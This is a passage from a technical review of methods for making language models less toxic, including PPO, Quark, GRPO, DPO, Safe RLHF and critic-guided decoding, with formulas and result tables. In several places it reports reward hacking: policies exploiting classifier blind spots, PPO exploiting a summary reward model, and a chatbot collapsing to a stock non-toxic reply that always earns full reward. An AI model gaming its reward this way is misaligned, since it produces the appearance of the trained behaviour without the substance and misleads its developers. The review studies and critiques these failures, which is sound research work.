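The improvement for GPT-J could be due to chance. Scores varied widely between comments. If the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of the difference with 400 comments is about 0.02, roughly the size of the improvement. The reduction for the middle model is about five standard errors. Hugging Face found the larger models harder to train, and they could collapse if the learning rate was too high. It also froze some of GPT-J's layers to fit the model into memory, and it suggests training more of them.

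The final scores came from an automatic metric in Hugging Face's own evaluation library. The company doesn't name the classifier behind the metric, so readers can't tell whether that classifier was independent of the reward. Hugging Face recommends checking detoxified models for fairness and diversity, but this test didn't cover either.

Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, report a larger effect on a much smaller model, the 90-million-parameter version of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. They ran 1.5 million comments from a political board on the forum 4chan through the chatbot. About 14% drew a toxic reply, which gave them some 210,000 comments for training.

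The reward combined three classifiers. Perspective screened for explicit abuse, a model trained on ToxiGen screened for implicit prejudice, and a new model classified the reply in the context of the conversation before it. Context matters for a chatbot because "I agree" is harmless by itself but can be toxic depending on the message it answers. The policy received +1 for a reply that passed and −1 for one that didn't.

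Before PPO, 23.9% of the chatbot's replies to the test comments were toxic. Three training runs reduced this to 10.9%, 5.9% and 4.9%. The lowest figure came from the run that sampled replies at random during training instead of always taking the most probable token.

The same three classifiers apparently scored the test replies, and the study reports no human ratings. A policy that had learned to exploit the classifiers' blind spots would score just as well as one that had become less toxic. The formula combining the first two classifiers correctly classified 86% of comments in an independent set, so its 14% error rate is well above the 4.9% it helped to measure.

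The chatbot also began to overfit after 10 to 20 training passes. Its replies depended less on what the user had written, and it often gave a stock reply that began "I'm not sure what you're talking about". This reply is never toxic, so it always gets the full reward. Automatic scores for grammar and coherence rose slightly in all three runs, but a polite, well-formed question would probably score well on both.

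### Training without a critic

The clearest comparison on toxicity itself comes from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which replaced PPO with a method based on ordinary language-model training that uses no critic or advantage estimates. The policy generates many texts, a classifier scores them, and the algorithm sorts them into five equal groups from worst to best. It puts a special token before each text to mark its group, then trains the policy to predict the texts given those tokens, with a KL penalty to keep the policy near the original model. To get non-toxic text, the user puts the token for the best group before the prompt.

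Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective as the reward, and ran their own version of PPO for comparison. They tested both methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations for each prompt.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxic at least once | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
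| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text. It is a rough measure of fluency, and lower is better. Both methods greatly reduced toxicity, but Quark reduced it slightly more and with a smaller loss of fluency. Quark's lead was a little larger on creative writing prompts, which neither method had trained on (0.193 to 0.234).

Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the human ratings matter. Lu and colleagues write that people found Quark's text less toxic than that of every other method, but their figures for RealToxicityPrompts show a tie with PPO: raters judged Quark less toxic in 12% of pairs and more toxic in 12%. Quark beat PPO by 15% to 8% on the creative-writing prompts, and it beat the original GPT-2 by 21% to 7%. The gap with GPT-2 looks modest beside the fall from 52% to 3.5% in the automatic figure, partly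 because raters compared single texts while the automatic figure counts the worst of 25.

Quark's result shows that a policy can unlearn toxicity in short texts without a critic, but not that the critic made PPO worse, since the two methods also differ in the loss, the form of the KL penalty, and other ways. The texts were also short, so a method that treats all tokens alike had few harmless ones that it could wrongly treat as toxic.

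Most developers of critic-free methods since then have aimed at reasoning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps most of PPO but replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer i, every token in that answer gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose that three answers out of four are non-toxic and earn 1, and the toxic one earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each non-toxic answer gets +0.58 and the toxic one gets −1.73. A closely related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, does not divide by the standard deviation. It subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, which gives +0.33 and −1. In both methods, the harmless opening of the toxic answer gets the same penalty as the insult.

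Rare toxicity causes a further problem for these methods. If all four answers to a prompt get a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If each answer independently had a 4.2% chance of being toxic, the rate reported for the smallest GPT-2, this would happen to 84% of groups, because $0.958^4 \approx 0.84$. Using prompts that provoke toxic answers reduces the problem, as does using graded scores, since four answers seldom get exactly the same score.

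Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, goes further and removes the separate reward model too. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

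The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)} \right)$$

If training has doubled the probability of a calm reply and halved that of an insulting one, then with β at 0.1 the difference in implicit reward is 0.14 and the modelled preference for the calm reply is only 53%. The loss therefore keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and the policy writes nothing during training, so it gets no correction for kinds of toxic text that it produces but that don't appear in the pairs.

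The survey of reinforcement learning for language models describes critic-free methods such as GRPO as the default. One reason is that the critic in PPO is usually a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory that training needs. Shan and colleagues add that critics are hard to train reliably. Neither reason is specific to toxicity, and both suggest that researchers gave up the critic for practical reasons, not because they had shown that token-level credit was useless.

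### A separate model for harm

A critic also doesn't determine how much helpfulness to give up for less harm. Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses separate models for the two aims and adjusts the balance between them during training, so developers don't have to fix the weights by hand. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers ranked answers on each aim and also marked every answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, including hate speech and offensive language.

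The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data train a cost model c, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. Its loss adds the safety labels to the usual comparison:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(z_1 c(x,y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(z_2 c(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, and z is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The added terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. A reward model trained on comparisons alone has no natural zero, but this cost model has one, so developers can set a limit in advance:

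$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

To enforce the limit, training subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and keeps adjusting that weight:

$$\log \mu_{k+1} = \log \mu_k + \alpha\, \mu_k \big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau\big)$$

With μ at 1 and α at 0.01, an average cost 2 above the limit raises μ to about 1.02, and the weight keeps growing until the average cost falls to the limit. Once the average is below the limit, μ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

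PPO then needs two advantages for every token, one for reward and one for cost. Apart from the clipping, it combines them as

$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A^{\,r} - \mu \hat A^{\,c}}{1+\mu}$$

A token that starts a useful but risky explanation might have a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.5. If the multiplier μ is 0.5, the total is +0.03, so training makes the token slightly more likely. If μ is 2, the total is −0.23 and training makes the token less likely, even though the value estimates are the same.

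Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Before each of the later rounds, they added new prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the model. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. These figures are better evidence than the toxicity scores from the PPO experiments, because people did the judging. But the test included prompts from the same attacks that supplied the training data, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of attack.

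The separate labels explain part of the gain. When Dai and colleagues ran ordinary PPO on a single overall preference, helpfulness improved much more than harmlessness. Crowdworkers also agreed less often on the single preference (62%) than on helpfulness (69%) or safety (67%). Dai and colleagues also tried combining the separate models with a fixed weight, testing seven values from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one aim to the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

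The limit applies only to the average cost, because a limit on every answer proved too hard to enforce. A model can therefore meet the limit even if a few of its answers are very harmful. For example, if 99 answers have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −3.46, which satisfies the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in the later rounds.

The average is also only an estimate from a sample of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee on it. They train against a stricter limit, with a margin for uncertainty, and then test the finished model on n prompts they had set aside. The model passes only if an upper bound on its average cost is within the limit:

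$$\bar c + \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\, t_{1-\delta,\,n-1} \le \tau$$

where $\bar c$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the costs, t comes from Student's t-distribution, and δ is the accepted risk of approving an unsafe model. Take a mean of −0.5, a standard deviation of 4, a limit of 0 and a risk of 10%. With 1,000 prompts the bound is −0.34 and the model passes. With 100 it is +0.02, and the procedure returns no model at all, even though the measured average is the same.

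In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the promised failure limit of 10% but isn't a strong test of it, because even a true failure rate of about 9.5% would produce 30 successes in a row about one time in 20. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the answers from a 3-billion-parameter version more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases, less harmless in 29 and equally harmless in 25.

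"Unsafe" in this guarantee means that the cost model's average score is too high. If the cost model misses politely worded prejudice, a language model that often produces it can still pass. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when people look for new ways round the defences. They trained with the leave-one-out method, which has no critic, so a constraint on harm doesn't require one.

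*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses harmful answers that are masked when costs are averaged. Its method compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. At every cost level, it aims to keep the share of answers above that level no larger than the reference model's. A single answer with a cost of +50 would then count as a violation if the reference never produced anything so harmful. Because the method aims only to be no worse than the reference, the quality of the reference is crucial.

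SafeDPO turns the constrained problem into supervised training in the style of DPO, so it needs neither sampling nor a critic. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that SafeDPO with a strong safety setting gave harmless answers in 78.6% of cases but won only 15.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The rival method reached 96.6% and 45.0%. A competitor's test isn't neutral, and other settings may balance safety and quality better, so the figures mainly show how much a safety method can reduce general quality.

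Later work still builds on Safe RLHF. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Safe RLHF objective standard and takes its harm scores from the cost model that Dai and colleagues' group released. Any blind spot in that cost model passes to every policy trained against it.

### Attempts to build a better critic

Shan and colleagues measured how accurate critics are by freezing an 8-billion-parameter policy and training critics to predict its success. For the correct values, they let the policy finish each partial answer several times and averaged the rewards. The task was mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

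Larger critics were no more accurate. Errors were similar from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and they varied widely between training runs that differed only in the random seed. The critics picked the better of two possible next passages 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the best of eight 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

Shan and colleagues suggest that a single pass through the network doesn't allow enough computation to judge how a partial answer will turn out. In their alternative, Generative Actor-Critic, the critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value depends on which policy will finish the text. This critic picked the best of two passages 71% of the time and the best of eight 33% of the time. GPT-5, given the same prompt but not trained on this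 policy's results, was much less accurate, so general ability doesn't replace knowledge of the particular policy.

The better critic led to a slightly better policy. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.9%, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for a version of PPO whose conventional critic got extra training before the policy started to learn. Shan and colleagues repeated the runs, and the three methods ranked in the same order. Each round with the better critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as in standard PPO.

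Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried smaller critics instead. They found that a critic of 0.6 billion parameters could guide a policy of 8 billion, though less well than a full-sized critic. Adding a second small critic hardly helped at first, since the two started from the same pretrained model and learned nearly the same thing. They then trained each critic on different answers to the same prompts and averaged the two estimates. They report that this beat classic PPO by about 3% to 6%, depending on the policy's size, and cut peak memory by 20%. They also ignored the advantages wherever the two critics agreed most closely, reasoning that the policy had little left to learn from those passages. These tests were also on mathematics.

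These gains are not evidence of reduced toxicity. A proof may fail because of one wrong step hundreds of tokens before the end, and that step is hard to locate, so a good critic can help a lot. An insult is usually confined to a few identifiable words, so even a crude method can find it in a short continuation, as Quark's results suggest. A critic would help more in long answers and conversations, where an early concession to the user can lead to harmful text several paragraphs later.

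These studies of toxicity, harm and mathematics are also limited in scale, with policies of at most 14 billion parameters. Their results don't show whether the developers of much larger commercial models use a critic when training for harmlessness.

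## Reweighting the next token with a critic

A critic can also steer a language model without changing its weights. This method, called value-guided decoding, shifts probability at each step towards the tokens with higher values. A developer can change the strength of the steering, swap in another critic or turn the steering off without retraining the model.

### Multiplying by a ratio of values

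Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, propose a simple rule for this, which they call CriticControl. It multiplies each token's probability by the value after the token, divided by the value before it:

$$\pi'(a_t\mid s_t) = \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

In the three-token example, the value before the choice is 0.75 and the values after A, B and C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Token A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9/0.75 = 0.60, B's rises from 0.30 to 0.32, and C's falls from 0.20 to 0.08. If the base model then finishes the sentence without further help, the chance of a non-toxic ending is

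$$0.60 \times 0.9 + 0.32 \times 0.8 + 0.08 \times 0.3 = 0.82$$

compared with 0.75 before.

When the reward is 1 for a non-toxic text and 0 for a toxic one, the ratio follows from Bayes' rule. The new probability of A is its share among those of the base model's texts that end well. If the decoder applies the rule at every token, the ratios multiply along the text, and every value except the first and last cancels:

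$$\prod_t \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{V(s_0)}$$

With an exact critic, a toxic text would have a probability of 0 because its reward is 0. This would give the same result as having the base model write many complete texts and discarding the toxic ones. Any toxicity that remains in practice therefore comes from errors in the critic, shortcuts in the decoding, or a difference between the classifier used for the reward and the one used in the test.

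### The exponential rule

Most later methods multiply by an exponential instead of a ratio. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive this rule as the best possible trade between value and departure from the base model. For a single choice of token, they maximise

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,V(a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}$$

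where V(a) is short for the value after token a. The second sum is the KL divergence. The weight λ has nothing to do with the λ in generalized advantage estimation. It is the inverse of the penalty β in the training objective, so a β of 0.1 corresponds to a λ of 10.

To find the maximum, define a candidate answer

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,e^{\lambda V(a)}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,e^{\lambda V(a)}$$

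Taking logarithms gives $\lambda V(a) = \log\left(\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{base}}(a)\right) + \log Z$. Substituting this into J, the base model's probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \log Z - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so only $\pi = \pi^*$ reaches the maximum. In practice, the decoder adds λV to each token's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) and normalises as usual.

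The table applies both rules to the example. The last two columns give the chance of a non-toxic ending after one reweighted choice and the KL divergence at that step.

| Rule | A | B | C | Non-toxic | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Exponential, λ = 2 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Exponential, λ = 5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
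| Exponential, λ = 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

At λ = 2 the two rules give nearly the same result. Raising λ further increases the value by less and less, because it can't exceed A's 0.9, while the output becomes steadily less varied. B is acceptable in most sentences, but it loses probability simply because A is slightly safer.

The two rules also suit different rewards. The ratio needs values that behave like probabilities, with a meaningful zero. The exponential rule gives the same result if 100 is added to every value, because the extra factor cancels in Z. It therefore works with a reward model trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural zero.

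Both rules use the value under the base model, so the estimate after C is calculated as if the base model will finish the sentence alone, even though the decoder will keep steering. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole texts. The optimum for whole texts replaces $e^{\lambda V(a)}$ with the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the base model's possible endings. At λ = 2 this gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. C loses less probability at this step because later steps can still steer some of the sentences that begin with it away from toxicity. By the end of the text, the chance of a non-toxic ending is 0.96. As λ grows, this whole-text rule approaches CriticControl's ratio.

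### CriticControl on GPT-2

Kim and colleagues train their critic on completions that the frozen model writes and a classifier scores, using the same kind of advantage estimates as PPO. To show the critic a wide range of texts, they raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. As a result, the critic estimates the expected reward of a more erratic policy than the one it later steers, a drawback they don't discuss.

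The toxicity test used GPT-2 Large. The reward came from a classifier trained on one of Jigsaw's public datasets, and the critic learned from completions of 90,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. At test time, the decoder reweighted the ten most probable tokens at each step. The model completed 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and Perspective scored the completions for toxicity.

Two of the baselines also adjust token probabilities but use language models as guides in place of a critic. GeDi uses a model that can write in either a toxic or a non-toxic mode, and applies Bayes' rule to work out which mode better explains the text with each candidate added. *DExperts* (2021) uses two models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text:

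$$\pi'(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{anti}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the expert gives C a probability of 0.1 and the anti-expert gives it 0.4, the factor is a quarter when α is 1. The guides compare how typical a token is of toxic and non-toxic writing. They don't estimate how this base model would finish the sentence.

| Method | Toxic probability | Perplexity |
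|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| CriticControl | 0.081 | 17.0 |

PPLM, the slow early method that adjusts the model's internal activations, barely reduced toxicity in this comparison. CriticControl had the lowest toxicity and stayed closest to the base model's perplexity. It also scored highest of the steered models on an automatic grammar test, at 0.81 compared with 0.84 for unsteered GPT-2.

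The lead in fluency is less certain than it appears in the table. Kim and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the other results from earlier publications. They sampled from the ten most probable tokens, which lowers perplexity by itself, and the copied results may come from a more permissive sampling rule.

The 0.081 is probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. Kim and colleagues say that they followed the set-up of the DExperts experiments, and the 0.520 for GPT-2 Large matches the figure that Lu and colleagues give for that share. There is some doubt, because Kim and colleagues also write that they evaluated 10,000 sentences in total, which would be one per prompt. If so, 0.081 would be a rate per single text and the comparison would be invalid. This reading is unlikely, because the rate would be about twice what Surana and colleagues measured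 for the smallest GPT-2 with no steering.

If the figures use the same metric, retraining worked better than steering. On a test of the same size and kind, PPO and Quark both got below 5%, with lower perplexity than CriticControl. However, Lu and colleagues used Perspective for both the reward and the test, whereas Kim and colleagues trained with a different classifier, so CriticControl was less able to exploit Perspective's weaknesses. Developers can also combine the two approaches. When Kim and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive film reviews, PPO alone produced a positive text 94% of the time, and adding the critic to the retrained model raised this to 99%.

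In the human comparison, three annotators judged each of 200 randomly chosen samples, and the majority decided. They found CriticControl's text less toxic than that of both GPT-2 and DExperts, about as fluent as GPT-2's and more fluent than DExperts'. This supports the automatic results without depending on Perspective or the choice of metric. Automatic scores may still overstate the size of the effect. In the film-review test, a classifier rated 90% of CriticControl's texts positive and 57% of GPT-2's, yet people found CriticControl's text more positive in 41% of pairs and less positive in 36%. They also preferred GPT-2's fluency, by 44% to 38%. Kim and colleagues suggest that forcing a positive ending onto a negative opening makes the text less natural, and the same could happen when a prompt leads towards an insult.

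### Learning values from existing comments

CriticControl's critic needs fresh text from the model. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, instead learn values from a fixed collection of human writing. Their method, ILQL, starts by training a language model on the collection in the ordinary way. A second network then reads the same texts and produces two kinds of estimate. Its V head gives the value of the text so far. Its Q head gives a value for every possible next token in a single pass:

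$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \text{expected reward after adding } a_t \text{ to } s_t$$

Since adding a token to a text has only one possible result, Q(s, a) is the same quantity as the value of the longer text. The two heads learn from each other. Leaving out a small discount for later rewards, Q moves towards the reward plus the next value, and V moves towards Q:

$$L_Q = \big(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2, \qquad L_V = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \quad u = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

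The second formula is the expectile loss. When τ is 0.5, the loss weights errors in both directions equally, and V settles at the average of Q over the tokens that people wrote. When τ is higher, the loss penalizes V more for being too low than too high, so V moves towards the highest Q among those tokens. In the three-token example, V is 0.75 at τ = 0.5, 0.78 at 0.6 and 0.87 at 0.9, and it approaches 0.9 as τ approaches 1.

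An ordinary critic gives C a value of 0.3, the average over good and bad continuations. If the data contain careful continuations of C that end decently, a high τ gives those more weight. This raises C's value, and the increase passes back to earlier tokens as Q and V update each other. Snell and colleagues call this multi-step learning and compare it with a single-step version, which sets τ to 0.5 and learns only how well the people who wrote the data did on average.

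A network that learns from a fixed collection has a characteristic weakness. The language model gives a small probability to tokens that never appeared in a similar place in the data, and nothing has corrected the Q values of those tokens. An overestimate is costly because the decoder exponentiates it. At λ = 32, a token whose Q is too high by 0.3 becomes about 15,000 times more probable than it should be. ILQL therefore adds a conservatism term to the loss:

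$$-\alpha \log \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

This is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, applied to the Q values. It raises Q for the token a person wrote and lowers it for the others.

To generate text, ILQL adds each token's advantage to its logit:

$$\pi'(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)\; e^{\lambda\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)}$$

V(s) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and what remains is the exponential rule. The real difference from Controlled Decoding lies in how the network learns its values, and from whose writing. (Snell and colleagues write β for the strength that is λ here.)

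### Toxicity on Reddit, and the price of a perfect score

Snell and colleagues trained on 4 million Reddit comments, with GPT-2 Small for every network. Each reply earned 0 if OpenAI's toxicity filter passed it, −5 if the filter marked it moderately toxic and −10 if highly toxic. They generated replies to 1,024 new posts and comments and scored them with the same filter. A model trained on all the comments averaged −3.51, and a model trained only on the non-toxic comments averaged −0.74. ILQL's replies all passed the filter, for an average of 0.0.

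The single-step version also reached 0.0, so the main result doesn't show that multi-step learning helps against toxicity. One likely reason is that the two versions were nearly the same, since ILQL used a τ of 0.6 on Reddit and the single-step version is defined by a τ of 0.5. Replying to one comment also leaves less room for planning than a conversation does. Multi-step learning scored better (−5.57 against −5.91) in a separate test, where a model had to learn about an image by asking questions that avoided yes-or-no answers.

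The appendices show the tradeoffs behind the perfect scores. Entropy measures how varied the replies are, although longer replies also raise it. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reply a person wrote. It is low for every method because a comment can have many good replies, but a drop to near zero is a warning sign.

| Method | λ | Toxicity reward | Entropy (nats) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
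| Trained on all comments | – | −3.51 | 138 | 7 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | – | −0.74 | 81 | 8 |
| ILQL | 4 | −0.47 | 151 | 8 |
| ILQL | 8 | −0.12 | 79 | 7 |
| ILQL | 32 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Single-step | 4 | −0.34 | 111 | 7 |
| Single-step | 8 | −0.07 | 38 | 3 |
| Single-step | 32 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0 |

A model choosing among about seven equally likely replies would have an entropy of 2 nats, because $e^2 \approx 7.4$. ILQL's perfect score therefore came from a model that had almost stopped varying its answers. The single-step version at λ = 32 gave the same answer practically every time. Its BERTScore, a looser measure of similarity in meaning, was also zero, while ordinary replies scored about 0.8 whether or not they resembled the human one. This suggests that its replies were empty and therefore could not be toxic.

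ILQL still did better than filtering the data when the two models' outputs were about equally varied. At λ = 8, its entropy was 79 nats, against 81 for the model trained on non-toxic comments, and its average penalty was a sixth as large. Overlap with human replies was nearly the same for both. The single-step version has almost the same trade-off between reward and entropy as ILQL. Between λ = 4 and λ = 8, ILQL reaches the single-step version's entropy of 111 nats at a reward of roughly −0.28, compared with −0.34 for the single-step version. That difference is too small to count as a gain from multi-step learning.

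Snell and colleagues attribute ILQL's advantage over filtering to noise in the toxicity labels. A filtered dataset keeps every comment that happened to pass, including borderline ones, and a model trained on it imitates them. A value network averages over many similar comments and gives the whole borderline region a low value. To test this explanation, they relabelled every moderately toxic comment at random as either harmless or highly toxic. The filtered model's score fell from −0.74 to −1.61, while the score of ILQL at λ = 8 fell only from −0.12 to −0.23, with its entropy nearly unchanged.

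In a small user study, 41 people answered 48 questions each. They rated 43 of 159 replies from the unfiltered model as toxic (27%), and 12 of 158 from the filtered one (8%). For ILQL, they rated 0 of 164 replies as toxic at λ = 32 and 4 of 164 (2%) at λ = 4. They also compared sets of five replies for diversity, and judged the λ = 4 set more diverse than the λ = 32 set in 282 of 289 cases.

The result at λ = 4 is the most persuasive in the study. This setting produced fewer toxic replies than filtering, as judged by human raters and measured by the filter, with no sign of a collapse in variety. However, the numbers are small and the raters saw replies from a bank of only 128 per model, so chance could explain part of the gap between 2% and 8%. Nobody asked the raters whether the replies were relevant or interesting.

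ILQL has no preference of its own for civility, and agents that Snell and colleagues trained to win upvotes wrote more toxic replies.

### What a token costs

All these methods run an extra network at every step, and the added computation depends mainly on how many candidates that network must evaluate separately. A Q head scores the entire vocabulary at once, while a V head has to evaluate the text once for each candidate, which would mean tens of thousands of evaluations per token. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses V because it is easier to learn, and limits the computation by scoring only the k most probable tokens, with k set to 20 in its comparison with tree search.

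The method of Han and colleagues uses m + kn units of computation per token, where m is the language model's computation per token, n is the critic's, and k is the number of candidate tokens the critic scores. With a critic a tenth the size of the model and k at 20, this is 3 times the computation of ordinary generation. An alternative is to write N complete answers and keep the one with the highest reward, which takes N(m + n). For 128 answers and a reward model the same size as the critic, this is about 141 times the computation of ordinary generation. Han and colleagues report results close to the best of 128 answers with at least six times less computation.

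Scoring only the top k candidates can let a rare slur through, because tokens outside the top k receive the average value of those inside. If k were 2 in the three-token example, C would get 0.85, the average of 0.9 and 0.8, instead of its true value of 0.3. At λ = 2, its probability would then fall only from 0.200 to 0.195. A sampling rule that excludes unlikely tokens altogether, such as the top-10 rule in the CriticControl experiment, prevents this problem.

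Han and colleagues train their value network on finished texts from the frozen model. They argue that values are easier to learn when the policy stays fixed than when it keeps changing, as it does in PPO. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred their method to PPO in 60% of comparisons. PPO earned a higher reward for conciseness, but GPT-4 judged its concise summaries worse, which suggests that PPO had exploited the reward model. These tests on summaries and general assistant dialogue show that the rule can compete with retraining, but they did not measure toxicity. The method needs only the model's token probabilities, so it also works with a commercial model whose weights are secret if the company reveals those probabilities.

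Controlled Decoding offers two ways to train the critic, which Mudgal and colleagues call a prefix scorer. The first is the usual method, which fits every prediction to the text's final reward and yields the base model's values as long as the base model wrote the texts. The second, CD-Q, fits each prediction to the average of the predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It can therefore learn from text the base model didn't write, though it must query the base model during training. Mudgal and colleagues also report that a trained scorer improved a different base model without further training. This is a little surprising, since values depend on which model will complete the text, and it suggests that similar models often go wrong in the same places.

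*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) trains GPT-2 Small on text labelled with the amount of some attribute, such as toxicity. The network learns to predict the final label from every prefix, so it works as a critic despite the word "reward" in the title. It learns how other writers ended the labelled texts, not how the model it steers would end them. Because the network reads only from left to right, it can store its computations on the earlier text and process just one new token per candidate. Scoring 20 candidates at each of 20 steps therefore takes 400 token computations. A network that had to reread the continuation for every candidate would need 4,200, not counting the prompt.

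| Method | Network trained | Text it learns from | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticControl | Critic on the frozen model | The model's own completions | Values for 10 candidates |
| ILQL | Network with Q and V heads | Existing comments | One pass for the whole vocabulary |
| Controlled Decoding | Prefix scorer | The model's own texts, or existing ones | One call for the whole vocabulary |
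| Value Augmented Sampling | Separate value network | The model's own texts | Values for k candidates |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding | GPT-2 Small | Labelled texts | One new token for each of k candidates |
| DExperts | Two guide models | Toxic and non-toxic texts | One pass through each guide |

DExperts takes two to three times as long as the base model alone, or 0.19 to 0.33 seconds for a 20-token continuation, depending on the size of its guide models. With guides of equal size, it is faster than GeDi, and both are about 100 times faster than PPLM. Critics of similar size should also be practical, though these timings come from GPT-2 on one graphics card.

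Other methods use a critic to choose between longer passages, to search a tree of continuations or to block tokens below a fixed threshold.

### Recent methods without a critic

A critic is necessary only if decoding relies on predictions from unfinished text. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-Regressive Biasing*, avoid the need for one by working on complete drafts. The model writes a continuation, and a toxicity classifier's gradients indicate which token changes would improve its score. The algorithm samples replacements, and the model writes a new draft with a penalty on tokens that differ in meaning from the replacements. After several rounds, the algorithm returns the draft that the classifier scored best.

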